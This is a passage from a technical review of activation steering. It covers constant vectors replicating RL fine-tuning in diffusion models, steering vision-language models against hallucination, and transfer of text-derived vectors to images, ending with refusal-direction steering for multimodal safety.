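| Wan2.2 | Score from fixed rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The figure above 100% is possible because an imperfect match to the tuned model's predictions can raise the reward as well as lower it. The evidence is weaker for video than for images. The researchers tested only two of the six tuned video models they examined, choosing those that clearly improved on the chosen reward, and the uncertainty range for Wan2.2 is 76% to 106%.

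They also trained the vectors from zero by reinforcement learning, with all the weights frozen. This recovered 103.6% of the gain on PickScore and 104.6% on OCR, so the small shortfall after velocity matching comes from the fitting, not from using constant vectors. In a comparison, 25 raters preferred the steered images to the original model's 60% to 65% of the time and to the tuned models' about half the time.

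On OCR, the fitted vectors recovered 94% of the reward but matched the tuned model's behaviour less closely, removing only 69% of the squared difference between the original and tuned models' velocity predictions. The vectors also reproduced side effects of the tuning. For a given prompt, the model tuned on PickScore produced images with only 0.517 of the original diversity, and the steered model's images had 0.522.

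### What the average misses

The mean difference may have scored low because it pointed in the right direction but was too short, or because it pointed in the wrong direction. To distinguish these causes, the researchers varied its length and split the fitted vectors into a part along the mean difference and a part perpendicular to it.

| Vectors added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Gain on OCR | Gain on PickScore |
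|---|---|---|
| None, tuned model instead | 0.344 | 1.560 |
| Fitted by velocity matching | 0.325 | 1.416 |
| Mean difference | 0.074 | 0.952 |
| Mean difference, lengthened to match the fitted vectors | 0.201 | 1.231 |
| Fitted, part along the mean difference only | 0.078 | 0.920 |
| Fitted, perpendicular part only | 0.312 | 0.542 |

For PickScore, the mean difference was mainly too short. For OCR, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the mean difference keeps 96% of their gain on its own (0.312 of 0.325). Lengthening the mean difference also raises its OCR gain to 58% of the tuned model's. The gains from the parallel and perpendicular parts add up to more than the full vectors' gain, which suggests that the two parts have partly overlapping effects.

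The average change in activations can fail as a steering vector even when another constant vector would work. Suppose a later layer responds to the square of an activation's second number, which starts at zero. Training changes half the tokens by (2, 1) and the other half by (2, −1), so the response rises by 1 for every token. The average change, (2, 0), has no effect on the response, but the constant (0, 1) also raises it by 1 for every token. Averaging gives the typical change inside the network, while velocity matching searches for any constant that affects the output in a similar way to training. The study doesn't establish that this kind of cancellation causes the OCR result, but the example shows why a mean difference that performs poorly is weak evidence against constant vectors in general.

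More than one constant vector works. On OCR, a fit that started from zero and one that started from the mean difference reached nearly the same gain, 0.317 and 0.324, although the cosine similarity between the two fitted vectors was only 0.33. The second vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the mean difference, so even almost parallel vectors can have very different effects. It would therefore be a mistake to call any one of these vectors the model's direction for writing text.

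One constant vector can also work across denoising steps when the change it replaces varies. In the model tuned on PickScore, the average change over the first five steps is nearly perpendicular to the change over the last five, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, but one constant for all the steps still did almost as well as separate constants for early and late steps. SHIFT likewise reuses its first-step vectors at every step. Konovalova and colleagues could also transfer these vectors between models. Vectors computed on the faster version of FLUX.1 left 156 nudity detections in the full version, almost the same as the 152 with the full version's own vectors.

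Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, use another alternative to the mean difference. They train a predictor to recognise a target class from activations, find the directions to which its output is most sensitive, and combine the leading ones into a fixed vector. They apply this vector at intermediate and low noise. At high noise, where labelled images gave no useful direction, they correct the pixels separately. On CIFAR-10, 96.6% of the images belonged to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for an existing method that computes gradients at every step. Most of these experiments used U-Nets, but an extension covers a diffusion transformer. The result measures only whether images reach the requested class, not the states on the way there.

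### How one shift can write different words

The same constant vector helps the model write "Tacos Save Lives" in one picture and "Honor Above All" in another. Because the vector contains no information about the prompt, the frozen network must supply the prompt-specific information. The researchers traced how it does so in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where image tokens attend to both the text and the rest of the image. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first.

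The researchers kept the steering vectors in place but replaced the text keys and values that image tokens attend to with those from the unsteered model. This left 20.5% of the OCR gain and 10.5% of the PickScore gain. The same replacement in the models tuned with reinforcement learning left 26.4% and 24.5%. Replacing the image keys and values that text tokens attend to preserved at least 84.4% of each of the four gains. Both steering and reinforcement learning therefore work mainly by changing the information that image tokens receive from the text.

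The researchers also derived how a shared shift produces different effects. Suppose an image token gives a share *m* of its attention to the text, and every text key moves by the same vector *δ*. The odds of attending to the text become

*m′*/(1 − *m′*) = *m*/(1 − *m*) × exp(*q · δ*/√*n*)

where *q* is the image token's query and *n* is the number of coordinates in it. If a token gives 20% of its attention to the text and the exponential equals 2, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the share becomes 33%. A token whose query is perpendicular to *δ* doesn't change. One constant can thus make some parts of the picture attend more to the prompt, and the prompt determines what they find there. This is exact for a single attention head with the queries and image tokens held fixed. In the full model, normalisation makes the shifts differ somewhat between tokens.

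By the same algebra, adding a constant to the keys should have no effect in cross-attention, where image tokens attend only to text tokens. The constant changes all of an image token's attention scores equally, so its attention weights stay the same. In Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention, a constant added only to the input of the key projection recovered none of the HPSv3 gain (−8%, within the margin of error), while a constant added to the whole text representation recovered 108%.

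The explanation works only for abilities the frozen model already has. When used to imitate models trained to draw six fictional people, the constants recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity. LoRA adapters, whose effect depends on the input, recovered 81% to 91% with the same number of parameters. The constants reproduced a person's general appearance but often gave them a different face.

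### Reaching a state and passing through a concept

The two studies test different claims. The reinforcement-learning study tests whether a constant vector can produce an outcome, and it uses strength 1 in all its main results. KANSteer tests whether increasing the strength moves the output through the right states in the right order. A constant vector that makes the model write legible text at strength 1 may not produce slightly legible text at lower strengths.

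Measuring traversability requires following one picture at a time, because average scores at several strengths don't show whether each picture changes gradually or suddenly. When the researchers shortened the fitted OCR vectors to the length of the mean difference, the gain fell from 0.325 to 0.157. That could mean that the words in each picture were half right, or that about half as many pictures improved. SHIFT's CLIP scores for Snoopy are ambiguous in the same way, falling from 26.5 to 23.4, 21.5, 18.7 and 16.7 as the steering strength rises through 0, 10, 15, 20 and 25. In the test on glasses, Konovalova and colleagues counted the pictures that contained them, and the share fell from 93% to 86%, 79% and 52%. Each person either has glasses or doesn't, so the gradual fall in the share comes from sudden changes in individual pictures.

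The reinforcement-learning results also suggest that KANSteer's straight vector may not have been the best one available. Both studies include a simple fit to activations that performs poorly. In the reinforcement-learning study, fitting constants to the model's output instead raised the recovered share of the GenEval gain from 12% to 96%. Nobody has tried this on hair curliness. The large residuals make it likely that the path at block 18 is bent, but the poor pictures may be due as much to the choice of vector.

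An experiment could separate the two by applying velocity matching to KANSteer's five levels. The steered model would receive the prompt for straight hair, and its target would be the same model's velocity prediction for wavy, curly or coily hair on the same noisy image. The researchers would fit three kinds of intervention to the same images:

| Intervention | Vector for level *k* | What it allows |
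|---|---|---|
| One direction | *αₖv*, with one *v* for all levels | A straight path |
| One constant per level | *sₖ*, the same for every image and patch | A bent path |
| Vectors that depend on the input | *sₖ*(*x*) | A bent path that also differs between images and patches |

If the single direction did as well as the separate constants, the failure in KANSteer's comparison would come from the estimator. If the separate constants did clearly better at the middle levels, the concept would not be linearly traversable at that location, even with the best single direction the method could find. If only the third kind did better, that would show that different images need different vectors, which is a separate problem from curvature. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, so each fit would have to be repeated from several starting points before a failure counted against linearity.

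The curliness levels would also need a definition that doesn't depend on one set of phrases. Researchers could use several wordings for each level, or ask people to rate the curliness of unsteered pictures and define the levels from those ratings. The same people could then rate versions of each picture steered at closely spaced strengths, to show whether the hair becomes wavy before it curls.

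## Steering vision-language models against hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) writes text about a picture, so researchers can judge a steering vector by comparing the text with what the picture contains. Most of this work tries to reduce object hallucination. For example, a model may mention a chair when describing a kitchen that has none, because kitchens usually have chairs.

### Measuring object hallucination

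CHAIR measures hallucination in captions, usually for several hundred photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects. Sentence-level CHAIR treats each caption as one sentence and gives the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Object-level CHAIR is the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated. Many researchers also report recall, the share of labelled objects that the captions mention.

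Suppose one photograph shows a person, a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and another shows a cat, a couch, a book and a remote control. The model's first caption includes all four objects and a car that isn't there. Its second caption includes the cat, couch and book but omits the remote control. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so sentence-level CHAIR is 50%. One of the eight objects mentioned is false, so object-level CHAIR is 12.5%. The captions cover seven of the eight real objects, so recall is 87.5%.

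POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The absent objects are random in the first setting, common in the "popular" setting, and often found alongside the image's real objects in the "adversarial" setting. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five of them about objects that are present. If it answers yes for all five and for two absent objects, its accuracy is 80%. A second model that answers yes for four of the present objects and none of the absent ones has an accuracy of 90%, although it misses an object that the first model found. Precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, is 71% for the first model and 100% for the second. Recall, the share of present objects that the model finds, is 100% for the first and 80% for the second.

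MME has 14 subtasks, which also use yes-or-no questions. Hallucination studies usually use the subtasks on existence, count, position and colour. Each picture has two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. A model that always answers yes scores 50, because it gets half the questions right but never both questions about the same picture.

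### VTI

Most later studies compare themselves with VTI, short for visual and textual intervention. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, began by adding noise to photographs and found that about 15% of the image encoder's features changed considerably. Averaging the features of many noisy copies reduced hallucination, whereas noise alone increased it. But averaging requires many runs of the encoder and loses detail. VTI therefore computes the effect of averaging in advance:

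1. Take 50 example images and make 50 randomly masked copies of each.
2. At every layer and position in the image encoder, average the activations of the copies and subtract the activation of the intact image.
3. Take the first principal component of these differences across the examples as the visual direction.

The model then adds this direction at every layer and position of the encoder for each new image. Liu and colleagues describe the copies as mildly corrupted, with a few patches masked, but their appendix gives a mask ratio of 0.99. If that is the share of patches removed, the direction points from real images towards almost blank ones, and the benefit would be hard to explain as stability under small disturbances.

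The textual direction comes from 50 accurate captions and hallucinated versions of them. GPT-3.5 listed objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, and LLaVA-1.5, a VLM from 2023, wrote new captions that included some of them. Liu and colleagues ran both captions in each pair with the same image and subtracted the false caption's last-token activation from the accurate caption's. They again took the first principal component of these differences and added it at every layer of the language model.

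These captions are poorly matched. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the accurate caption has about 130 words and the false one about 80. The false caption also expresses uncertainty about what one man is doing. If other pairs differ in the same way, the direction may represent length and hedging as well as accuracy. It might even represent having already written a long caption, which would make the model more likely to stop.

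On 500 COCO images, VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR from 51.0% to 35.8%. The visual direction alone lowered it to 43.2% and the textual direction alone to 41.0%, so both contribute. With the textual direction, the model also attended more to the image and less to earlier text as it generated words. This suggests that it relied more on the image, though more attention does not guarantee a more accurate description.

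### Removing a subspace and steering both ways

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, compare VTI with Nullu, which removes directions instead of adding one. Nullu contrasts hallucinated and accurate samples to find several directions that together span a hallucination subspace. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the removal is

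*a′* = *a* − *VVᵀa*

This is projection removal with more than one direction. For example, if the first two coordinates span the subspace, the activation (2, 3, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1). Nullu builds the edit into the model's weights, so it adds no computation at inference. But the edit also removes any legitimate information that lies in the same subspace.

Activation Steering Decoding, a 2025 method by Su and colleagues, computes two sets of scores for the next word at each step, the first while steering the model away from hallucination and the second while steering towards it. It then combines them to penalise words that score higher in the second set. Suppose "car" scores 2 in the first set and 4 in the second, while "tree" scores 3 in both. Doubling the first set and subtracting the second gives 0 for "car" and 3 for "tree".

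Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Steer Where It Matters* that Activation Steering Decoding lowers LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR from 46.0% to 40.0% and raises its recall from 78.9% to 82.0%.

### Departures from one fixed vector

A fixed vector makes the same change for every question, image and generated word. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose a vector according to the meaning of the question. They divided questions from two benchmarks into four clusters, paired each question with a right and a wrong answer, and computed a "truthfulness" vector for each cluster. For a new question, the method finds the cluster with the most similar text and adds that cluster's vector to some of the attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within an attention layer. It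 uses the heads with the largest differences between right and wrong answers.

The method also adds a visual vector that stays the same for every question. Yin and colleagues computed it by contrasting a clean picture paired with a correct list of its objects against a noisy picture paired with a false list. Both the image and the text differ between the two pairs, so the vector may represent false text as well as poor visibility.

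Choosing among the four vectors worked better on MME than combining them into one. But choosing among vectors can't explain the method's success on CHAIR if every picture comes with the same request for a description, as it usually does. The method chooses a vector based only on the text of the request, so it would choose the same one every time.

Shi and colleagues optimise a single vector on one example. They find a picture that the VLM describes accurately only some of the time, and take one good and one bad caption that it wrote. They then adjust the vector's 4,096 numbers to make the good caption more likely and the bad one less likely. A penalty keeps the vector close to an anchor. To compute the anchor, they have a text-to-image model redraw the picture from the VLM's caption, then subtract the features of the new picture from those of the original, each with its own weight. They use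 the same finished vector for all later pictures.

The choice of examples mainly affected recall. Vectors from ten randomly chosen examples gave an average sentence-level CHAIR of 24.6%, about the same as the 25.8% from selected examples. But recall was 67.4% with random examples and 77.6% with selected ones, compared with 81.0% for the unsteered model. The random vectors reduced hallucination but also made the model leave out more real objects.

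Zhang, Li and colleagues vary the strength from word to word in a method called TLVS. For each word in an answer, they measure

*Δ* = log *p*(word | image, earlier words) − log *p*(word | no image, earlier words)

If the image raises the probability of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.8, then *Δ* = log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1. For "the", *Δ* may be close to 0. The paper found that most words barely depend on the image, so averaging over all of them dilutes the few useful differences. It therefore subtracts the average activation of the least sensitive words from that of the most sensitive ones. This contrast could also capture grammar, because the sensitive words are probably more often nouns.

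A second stage adjusts the vectors using answers in which people had corrected hallucinations. For each token it generates, TLVS runs the model with and without the image and steers more strongly when the two sets of probabilities differ more. This increases the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

Adapting the steering strength was important for keeping real objects in the responses. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 50.3% of the objects it should have. At a fixed strength, the initial vectors reduced this coverage to 45.4% and the refined ones to 44.5%. With adaptive strength, coverage rose to 51.8%, while the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 19.7%. The method uses the second run of the model to determine when the image matters, so the improvement does not show that the vector itself represents reliance on the image.

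*SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored vector with a small trained network, 0.14% the size of the VLM. The user supplies a target prompt and a contrasting one, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels obligatory". At each layer, an attention module compares the activations for the two prompts with the model's current activation and computes a change to it. A second module, called a gate, scales that change separately for each coordinate.

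Sivakumar and colleagues trained SteerVLM's network on a larger VLM's steered responses to images. They report that it also outperforms earlier interventions on hallucination benchmarks, although the training prompts concern topics and attitudes rather than hallucination. SteerVLM is evidence that a short description of a contrast can guide a VLM. It is weaker evidence about linearity, because the trained network can make a different, non-linear change for every token.

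### Gains and baselines

The table gives each score before and after steering. CHAIR is at the sentence level, and POPE is average accuracy.

| Method | Model | CHAIR | Recall in captions | POPE | MME, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 35.8% | 75.2% → 76.8% | 79.8% → 86.5% | – |
| VTI | InstructBLIP | 54.0% → 43.4% | 71.1% → 70.1% | 76.3% → 81.8% | – |
| Activation Steering Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | 46.0% → 40.0% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 85.1% → 87.9% | – |
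| Vector chosen by question | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 30.8% | – | 81.4% → 86.8% | 565 → 660 |
| Vector chosen by question | Qwen-VL | – | – | 83.7% → 87.6% | 587 → 633 |
| Vector from one example | LLaVA-1.5 | 53.0% → 28.8% | 81.0% → 77.3% | 79.8% → 86.3% | 643 → 700 |
| TLVS | LLaVA-1.5 | 46.0% → 31.2% | 78.9% → 82.2% | 85.1% → 89.8% | – |
| TLVS | Qwen2.5-VL | 24.0% → 12.0% | 86.7% → 83.9% | 86.9% → 87.3% | – |

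The baselines vary almost as much as the methods. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scores between 79.8% and 85.1% on POPE, probably because of differences in prompts and decoding settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues report the highest baseline, and in their comparison VTI scores 84.8%, slightly below the unsteered model. On MME, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scores 78 points higher in Shi and colleagues' paper than in Yin and colleagues'. Against the higher baseline, the 95-point gain from choosing vectors by question would shrink to about 17 points.

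Most of the evidence also comes from LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and the original Qwen-VL, which all date from 2023. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, TLVS gains only 0.4 points on POPE, compared with 4.7 on LLaVA-1.5. It still halves sentence-level CHAIR, so steering can reduce hallucination in a stronger model's captions, but recall falls by 2.8 points.

### Caption length

A model can lower CHAIR by writing less. In the earlier example, suppose the first caption mentioned the bench and the car only in its final sentence, and the model stopped before writing that sentence. Both CHAIR scores would fall to 0 and recall would fall from 87.5% to 75%, although the model had recognised nothing new. If the missing sentence mentioned only the car, recall would not fall, so stable recall does not rule out an effect of length.

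Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by increasing the steering strength of VTI and Nullu. With VTI, captions became shorter as CHAIR fell. To find out why, they gave the steered and unsteered models the same text and compared scores at each position. They measured

margin = highest score of any other token − score of the end-of-text token

The margin is the score of the best ordinary word minus the score of the end token. If the word scores 9 and the end token 5, the margin is 4. A model that always chooses the highest-scoring token stops once the margin drops below zero. VTI consistently lowered the margin, making the model more likely to stop early.

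Nullu kept captions about the same length or made them slightly longer, but the model used rare words more often and common words less often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat this as another sign that steering disturbs ordinary writing. The evidence is weaker than for VTI, because many hallucinations are of common objects such as chairs and cars, so removing only the false mentions would also make common words less frequent.

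They blame the contrast between clean and randomly corrupted images, which affects hallucination and general writing behaviour together. Their alternative, MESA, tries to create a cleaner contrast:

1. Record the model's next-word probabilities for intact images and for images that are noisy, masked, blurred, shuffled or missing.
2. Train a small network to alter the image tokens so that the probabilities resemble those for damaged images. A second objective keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values.
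3. Subtract the altered activations from the original ones and take the first principal component at each layer.
4. Add these vectors to the activations of the words the model generates.

The first objective covers the 50 most likely words. The second leaves out the top five, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues expect most hallucinations to arise. On LLaVA-1.5, the two objectives together reduced sentence-level CHAIR from 48.8% to 31.0%. The first alone reduced it only to 46.4%, and the second alone to 41.6%. The second objective's larger effect is puzzling, because that objective does not train the network to cause hallucinations. This result casts doubt on the claim that MESA works by isolating a hallucination direction.

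We can roughly estimate how much of each improvement changes in caption length could explain by assuming that every part of a caption is equally likely to contain a hallucination. If 51.2% of captions are free of hallucinations at the original length, shortening them to 81.4% of that length should raise the share to 0.512^0.814 ≈ 58%, for an expected CHAIR score of 42%. The table applies this calculation to the experiments that report length, and lists length and recall before and after steering. The first row comes from Liu and colleagues and the rest from Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

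| Model and method | Average length | Recall | CHAIR, unsteered | CHAIR expected from length alone | CHAIR, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI | 102.2 → 93.8 | 75.2% → 76.8% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI | 98.7 → 80.3 | 77.7% → 75.1% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Nullu | 98.7 → 97.8 | 77.7% → 75.1% | 48.8% | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MESA | 98.7 → 93.5 | 77.7% → 75.8% | 48.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% |
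| Qwen-VL, VTI | 82.4 → 70.1 | 72.7% → 72.3% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen-VL, Nullu | 82.4 → 81.0 | 72.7% → 71.8% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen-VL, MESA | 82.4 → 83.7 | 72.7% → 72.7% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 29.0% |

Caption length alone could explain almost all of VTI's effect in the second row, but it explains only about 3 of the 15 points in the first. Liu and colleagues chose their steering strengths for CHAIR to keep captions at a similar length, so the outcome evidently depends on tuning. The calculation would underestimate the effect of length if models hallucinate more towards the end of a caption.

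MESA on Qwen-VL comes closest to matching the unsteered model's recall and caption length. Recall is unchanged and captions are slightly longer, while CHAIR falls by almost ten points. Nullu also preserves caption length, but its gains are smaller and it loses some recall. On LLaVA-1.5, MESA matches the unsteered model less closely when the model samples its words instead of always choosing the most likely one. Captions are then 9% to 10% shorter, and recall falls by 0.9 to 4.2 points.

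### Reliance on the image, caution or style

Steering can't improve answers to yes-or-no questions by changing their length, but it can by making the model more cautious. On POPE's popular setting, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 79% to 93% but lowered its recall from 90% to 78%. These figures imply that the share of yes answers fell from about 57% to 42%, so part of the gain may come from a general shift towards answering no.

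Other results don't fit a general increase in caution. In the original VTI experiments, precision rose from 82% to 92% and recall from 77% to 82% in the same setting. The method of Yin and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's average recall from 73% to 87% with almost no loss of precision. Their unsteered model answered "no" too often, and steering corrected this. The method also raised accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 53% to 62%, and on ViQuAE, which tests factual knowledge, from 43% to 56%. Those gains suggest that the method's vectors do more than increase the model's reliance on the image, and help it choose correct answers in general.

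The fixed vectors probably mix all three influences. VTI's textual direction comes from captions that can differ in style, and it also affects the end token, so it changes more than accuracy. The fixed-strength vectors in TLVS reduce coverage, which looks like caution. MESA's result on Qwen-VL is the best evidence that a fixed vector can reduce hallucination without shortening captions or omitting real objects, but it does not show that the model uses the image more.

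A test with pairs of pictures could separate reliance from caution. Each pair would be identical except that one picture contains a dog. For both, researchers would measure the log odds of answering yes to "Is there a dog in the image?", which are positive when yes is the more likely answer. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | With dog | Without dog | Difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
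| Unsteered | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| More cautious | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| More reliant on the image | 4 | −1 | 5 | 2 of 2 |

The cautious model answers both questions correctly, but the picture affects its answers no more than before. Researchers could get the same result without a steering vector by requiring log odds above 2 for a "yes". Only the third model responds more strongly to the dog's presence. Caution may still be useful, for example when a model should refuse a question that the picture can't answer, but it is a different ability from responding to what the picture shows.

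For captions, researchers could give the steered and unsteered models the same preceding words and compare the probabilities they assign to objects that are in the image and objects that aren't. Steering that made the model more cautious would lower both, while steering that made it rely more on the image would mainly lower the probabilities of absent objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on one answer and found that a fixed steering strength disturbed many words unrelated to hallucination and some correct descriptions.

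To control for style, the contrast set could use captions of equal length that differ only in one object. If the resulting vector still reduced hallucination compared with an unsteered model made to write captions as long as the steered model's, style and early stopping would be unlikely explanations.

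## Transfer experiments: vectors taken from text and applied to images

Most contrast sets for reducing hallucination include pictures, which are harder to collect and match than sentences. Developers usually build a VLM around an existing language model and then train the combination further. The language model keeps the same number and width of layers, so a vector computed only from sentences fits into the VLM without conversion. Only experiments can show whether the vector still represents the same concept when the input is a picture.

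### Spatial relations and counting

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only models and added them to the VLMs built on those models. The vectors for PaliGemma2-3B and PaliGemma2-10B came from Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, and those for Idefics3-8B came from Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, the researchers collected 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" for spatial relations, or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket" for counting.

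The vectors come from three methods. Mean shift is the mean difference between the marked words and the other words in the same sentences. The linear probe is a classifier trained on the same two groups. The third method averages the sparse-autoencoder features that respond most to the marked words, after another language model has filtered out unrelated features. The resulting spatial vector represents spatial words in general, not the direction from "left" to "right". It may also represent grammar, because the marked words in the spatial examples are prepositions and most of the other words are not.

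Gan and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength using 500 to 600 questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, and tested the vectors on 150 others. They added each vector to the tokens of the question, the image tokens or both. For comparison, they prompted the models with the best of 30 written instructions to pay attention to the concept. They then tested the vectors on five other datasets. The largest gains were 15.8 and 34.2 percentage points, each from one model and one method.

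| Test | Best result | Before | After | Average gain of that method over three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A, spatial relations | PaliGemma2-3B, linear probe | 62.7% | 78.5% | 6.3 points |
| CLEVR, counting | Idefics3-8B, mean shift | 59.8% | 94.0% | 19.6 points |

These are relative gains of 25% and 57%. Across all five datasets and three models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points with mean shift, 6.0 with the sparse autoencoder, 3.9 with the probe and 1.0 with prompting. Gan and colleagues kept the layers and strengths from CV-Bench, but used 25 or 50 examples from each new dataset to decide which tokens to steer.

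How much these results show about transfer to images depends on which tokens the vector is added to. On CV-Bench's spatial questions, mean shift raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.3 points when added to the question's tokens, but changed it by between −0.7 and 3.3 points when added to the image tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing how the model represents the question. The differences are also small. The largest, 7.3 points, is 11 questions out of 150.

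The effect may not be specific to the intended concept either. A vector for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers to spatial questions. Without steering, Idefics3 scored lower on CLEVR than on the harder Super-CLEVR (59.8% against 66.5%), and all three kinds of vector raised its CLEVR score by at least 24 points. Something other than poor counting may have lowered its unsteered score. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would help to rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations, but Gan and colleagues don't report one.

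### Text vectors at image positions

Gan and colleagues tested the image tokens more directly, using colours. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector from the text-only Gemma2-9B to its image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. In other examples, green passed through teal on the way to blue, and red passed through purple. A vector that only promoted the word "red" would not explain why "orange" became more likely in between. The natural order of the intermediate colours is evidence of traversability, though from only a few simple images.

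*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports similar transfer for emotions. Adding text-derived vectors at the image-token positions of Qwen3-VL, at a strength of 0.5, raises the log probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one image collection and 4.77 on another. Vectors computed from images have a similar effect, but their cosine similarity to the text vectors is low. Different vectors for legible text in Stable Diffusion 3.5 also had similar effects, so successful transfer does not imply that text and images produce the same direction.

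Some models generate both text and images, so vectors can be transferred in either direction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tests eight concepts in three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. It measures recovery, which is the effect of a transferred vector divided by the effect of a vector computed from the same kind of data as the output. For every concept except spatial relations, text vectors recovered more than 80% of the effect on images at some range of layers in all three models.

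A high recovery can also mean that the image vector used for comparison is weak. Text vectors recovered 110% on average in Emu3.5 and 120% in Liquid, compared with 84% at UniAR's middle layers. But the image vectors scored only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid on the study's measure of steering, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying these scores by the recoveries suggests that text vectors scored roughly 0.5 in Emu3.5 and Liquid and 0.7 in UniAR, so they probably worked best in the model with the lowest recovery.

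*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) transferred whole tasks from text to images. Luo and colleagues gave a model five written examples of a task, such as "Greece : Athens" for naming capitals, and stored the activation at the token just before an answer. They then gave the model a picture with no instruction and replaced the activation at the corresponding position with the stored one. Over six tasks, the VLM Idefics2 answered 51% correctly this way, compared with 1% without the replacement and 18% with the written examples in its prompt. Activations from the text-only model that Idefics2 was built on worked about as well, at 52%. This is strong evidence of transfer, but not of linearity, because the experiment replaced the whole activation instead of adding a direction.

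### Refusal directions and the offset of images

Text-derived vectors would be especially useful for safety, because harmful requests are much easier to collect than harmful images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed refusal directions from each model's activations at the last input token, using up to 100 malicious requests that the model refused and 100 ordinary ones that it answered. They then asked the models to describe safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset.

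They first amplified each activation's component along the refusal direction. At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction transfers to some extent. But at one layer, Gemma3 refused 96.4% of the safe images. Activations for both safe and unsafe images had large positive projections onto the direction, apparently because image inputs share a component that points towards refusal regardless of what the image shows. This constant offset resembles the modality gap in CLIP.

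Their solution, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), works as follows:

1. Run 128 randomly coloured images through the model and average their activations. These images have visual features but no meaningful content. Subtract this average from the activation of each new input.
2. Project the centred activation onto the refusal direction, scaled to length one. If the reading is negative, change nothing.
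3. If the reading is positive, add a vector along the refusal direction. Its length is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two centroids, the average activations for refused and answered text requests.
4. Do this at only one layer. The choice depends on how well the direction agrees with one from other requests, how accurately the centroids classify those requests, and how clearly harmless requests fall on the answering side.

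Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the coloured images have an average activation of (5, 6):

| Image | Activation | Reading | Centred activation | Centred reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | (7, 9) | 7 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| Safe | (4, 8) | 4 | (−1, 2) | −1 |

Both readings are positive before centring, so without that step MARS would steer both images towards refusal instead of only the unsafe one. Suppose the centred centroids are (6, 0) for refused requests and (−3, 0) for answered ones. The unsafe image is then 5 units from the refused centroid and 5.8 from the answered one, so MARS adds (5, 0) and the activation becomes (12, 9).

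Centring does not change the order of images along the refusal direction, because it subtracts the same amount from every reading. In the example, the two readings are 3 apart before and after centring. D'Incà and colleagues report that centring increases separation, but they measure it by cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the activations. The difference between the two cosines rises from 0.17 to 1.00, mostly because the centred activations are much shorter. Centring's only effect on which images are steered is to move the threshold from 0 to the average reading of the coloured images.

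This threshold matters because MARS resembles a classifier that triggers a large intervention. The size of the step does not depend on how positive the reading is, so a centred reading of 0.01 triggers a full step, just as a reading of 2 does. In the example, the step raises the unsafe image's centred reading to 7, above the refused requests' average of 6.

### Results and costs of MARS

The table gives the share of images that each model refused to describe.

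| Model | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS without centring | Safe, unsteered | Safe, MARS | Safe, MARS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 26.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
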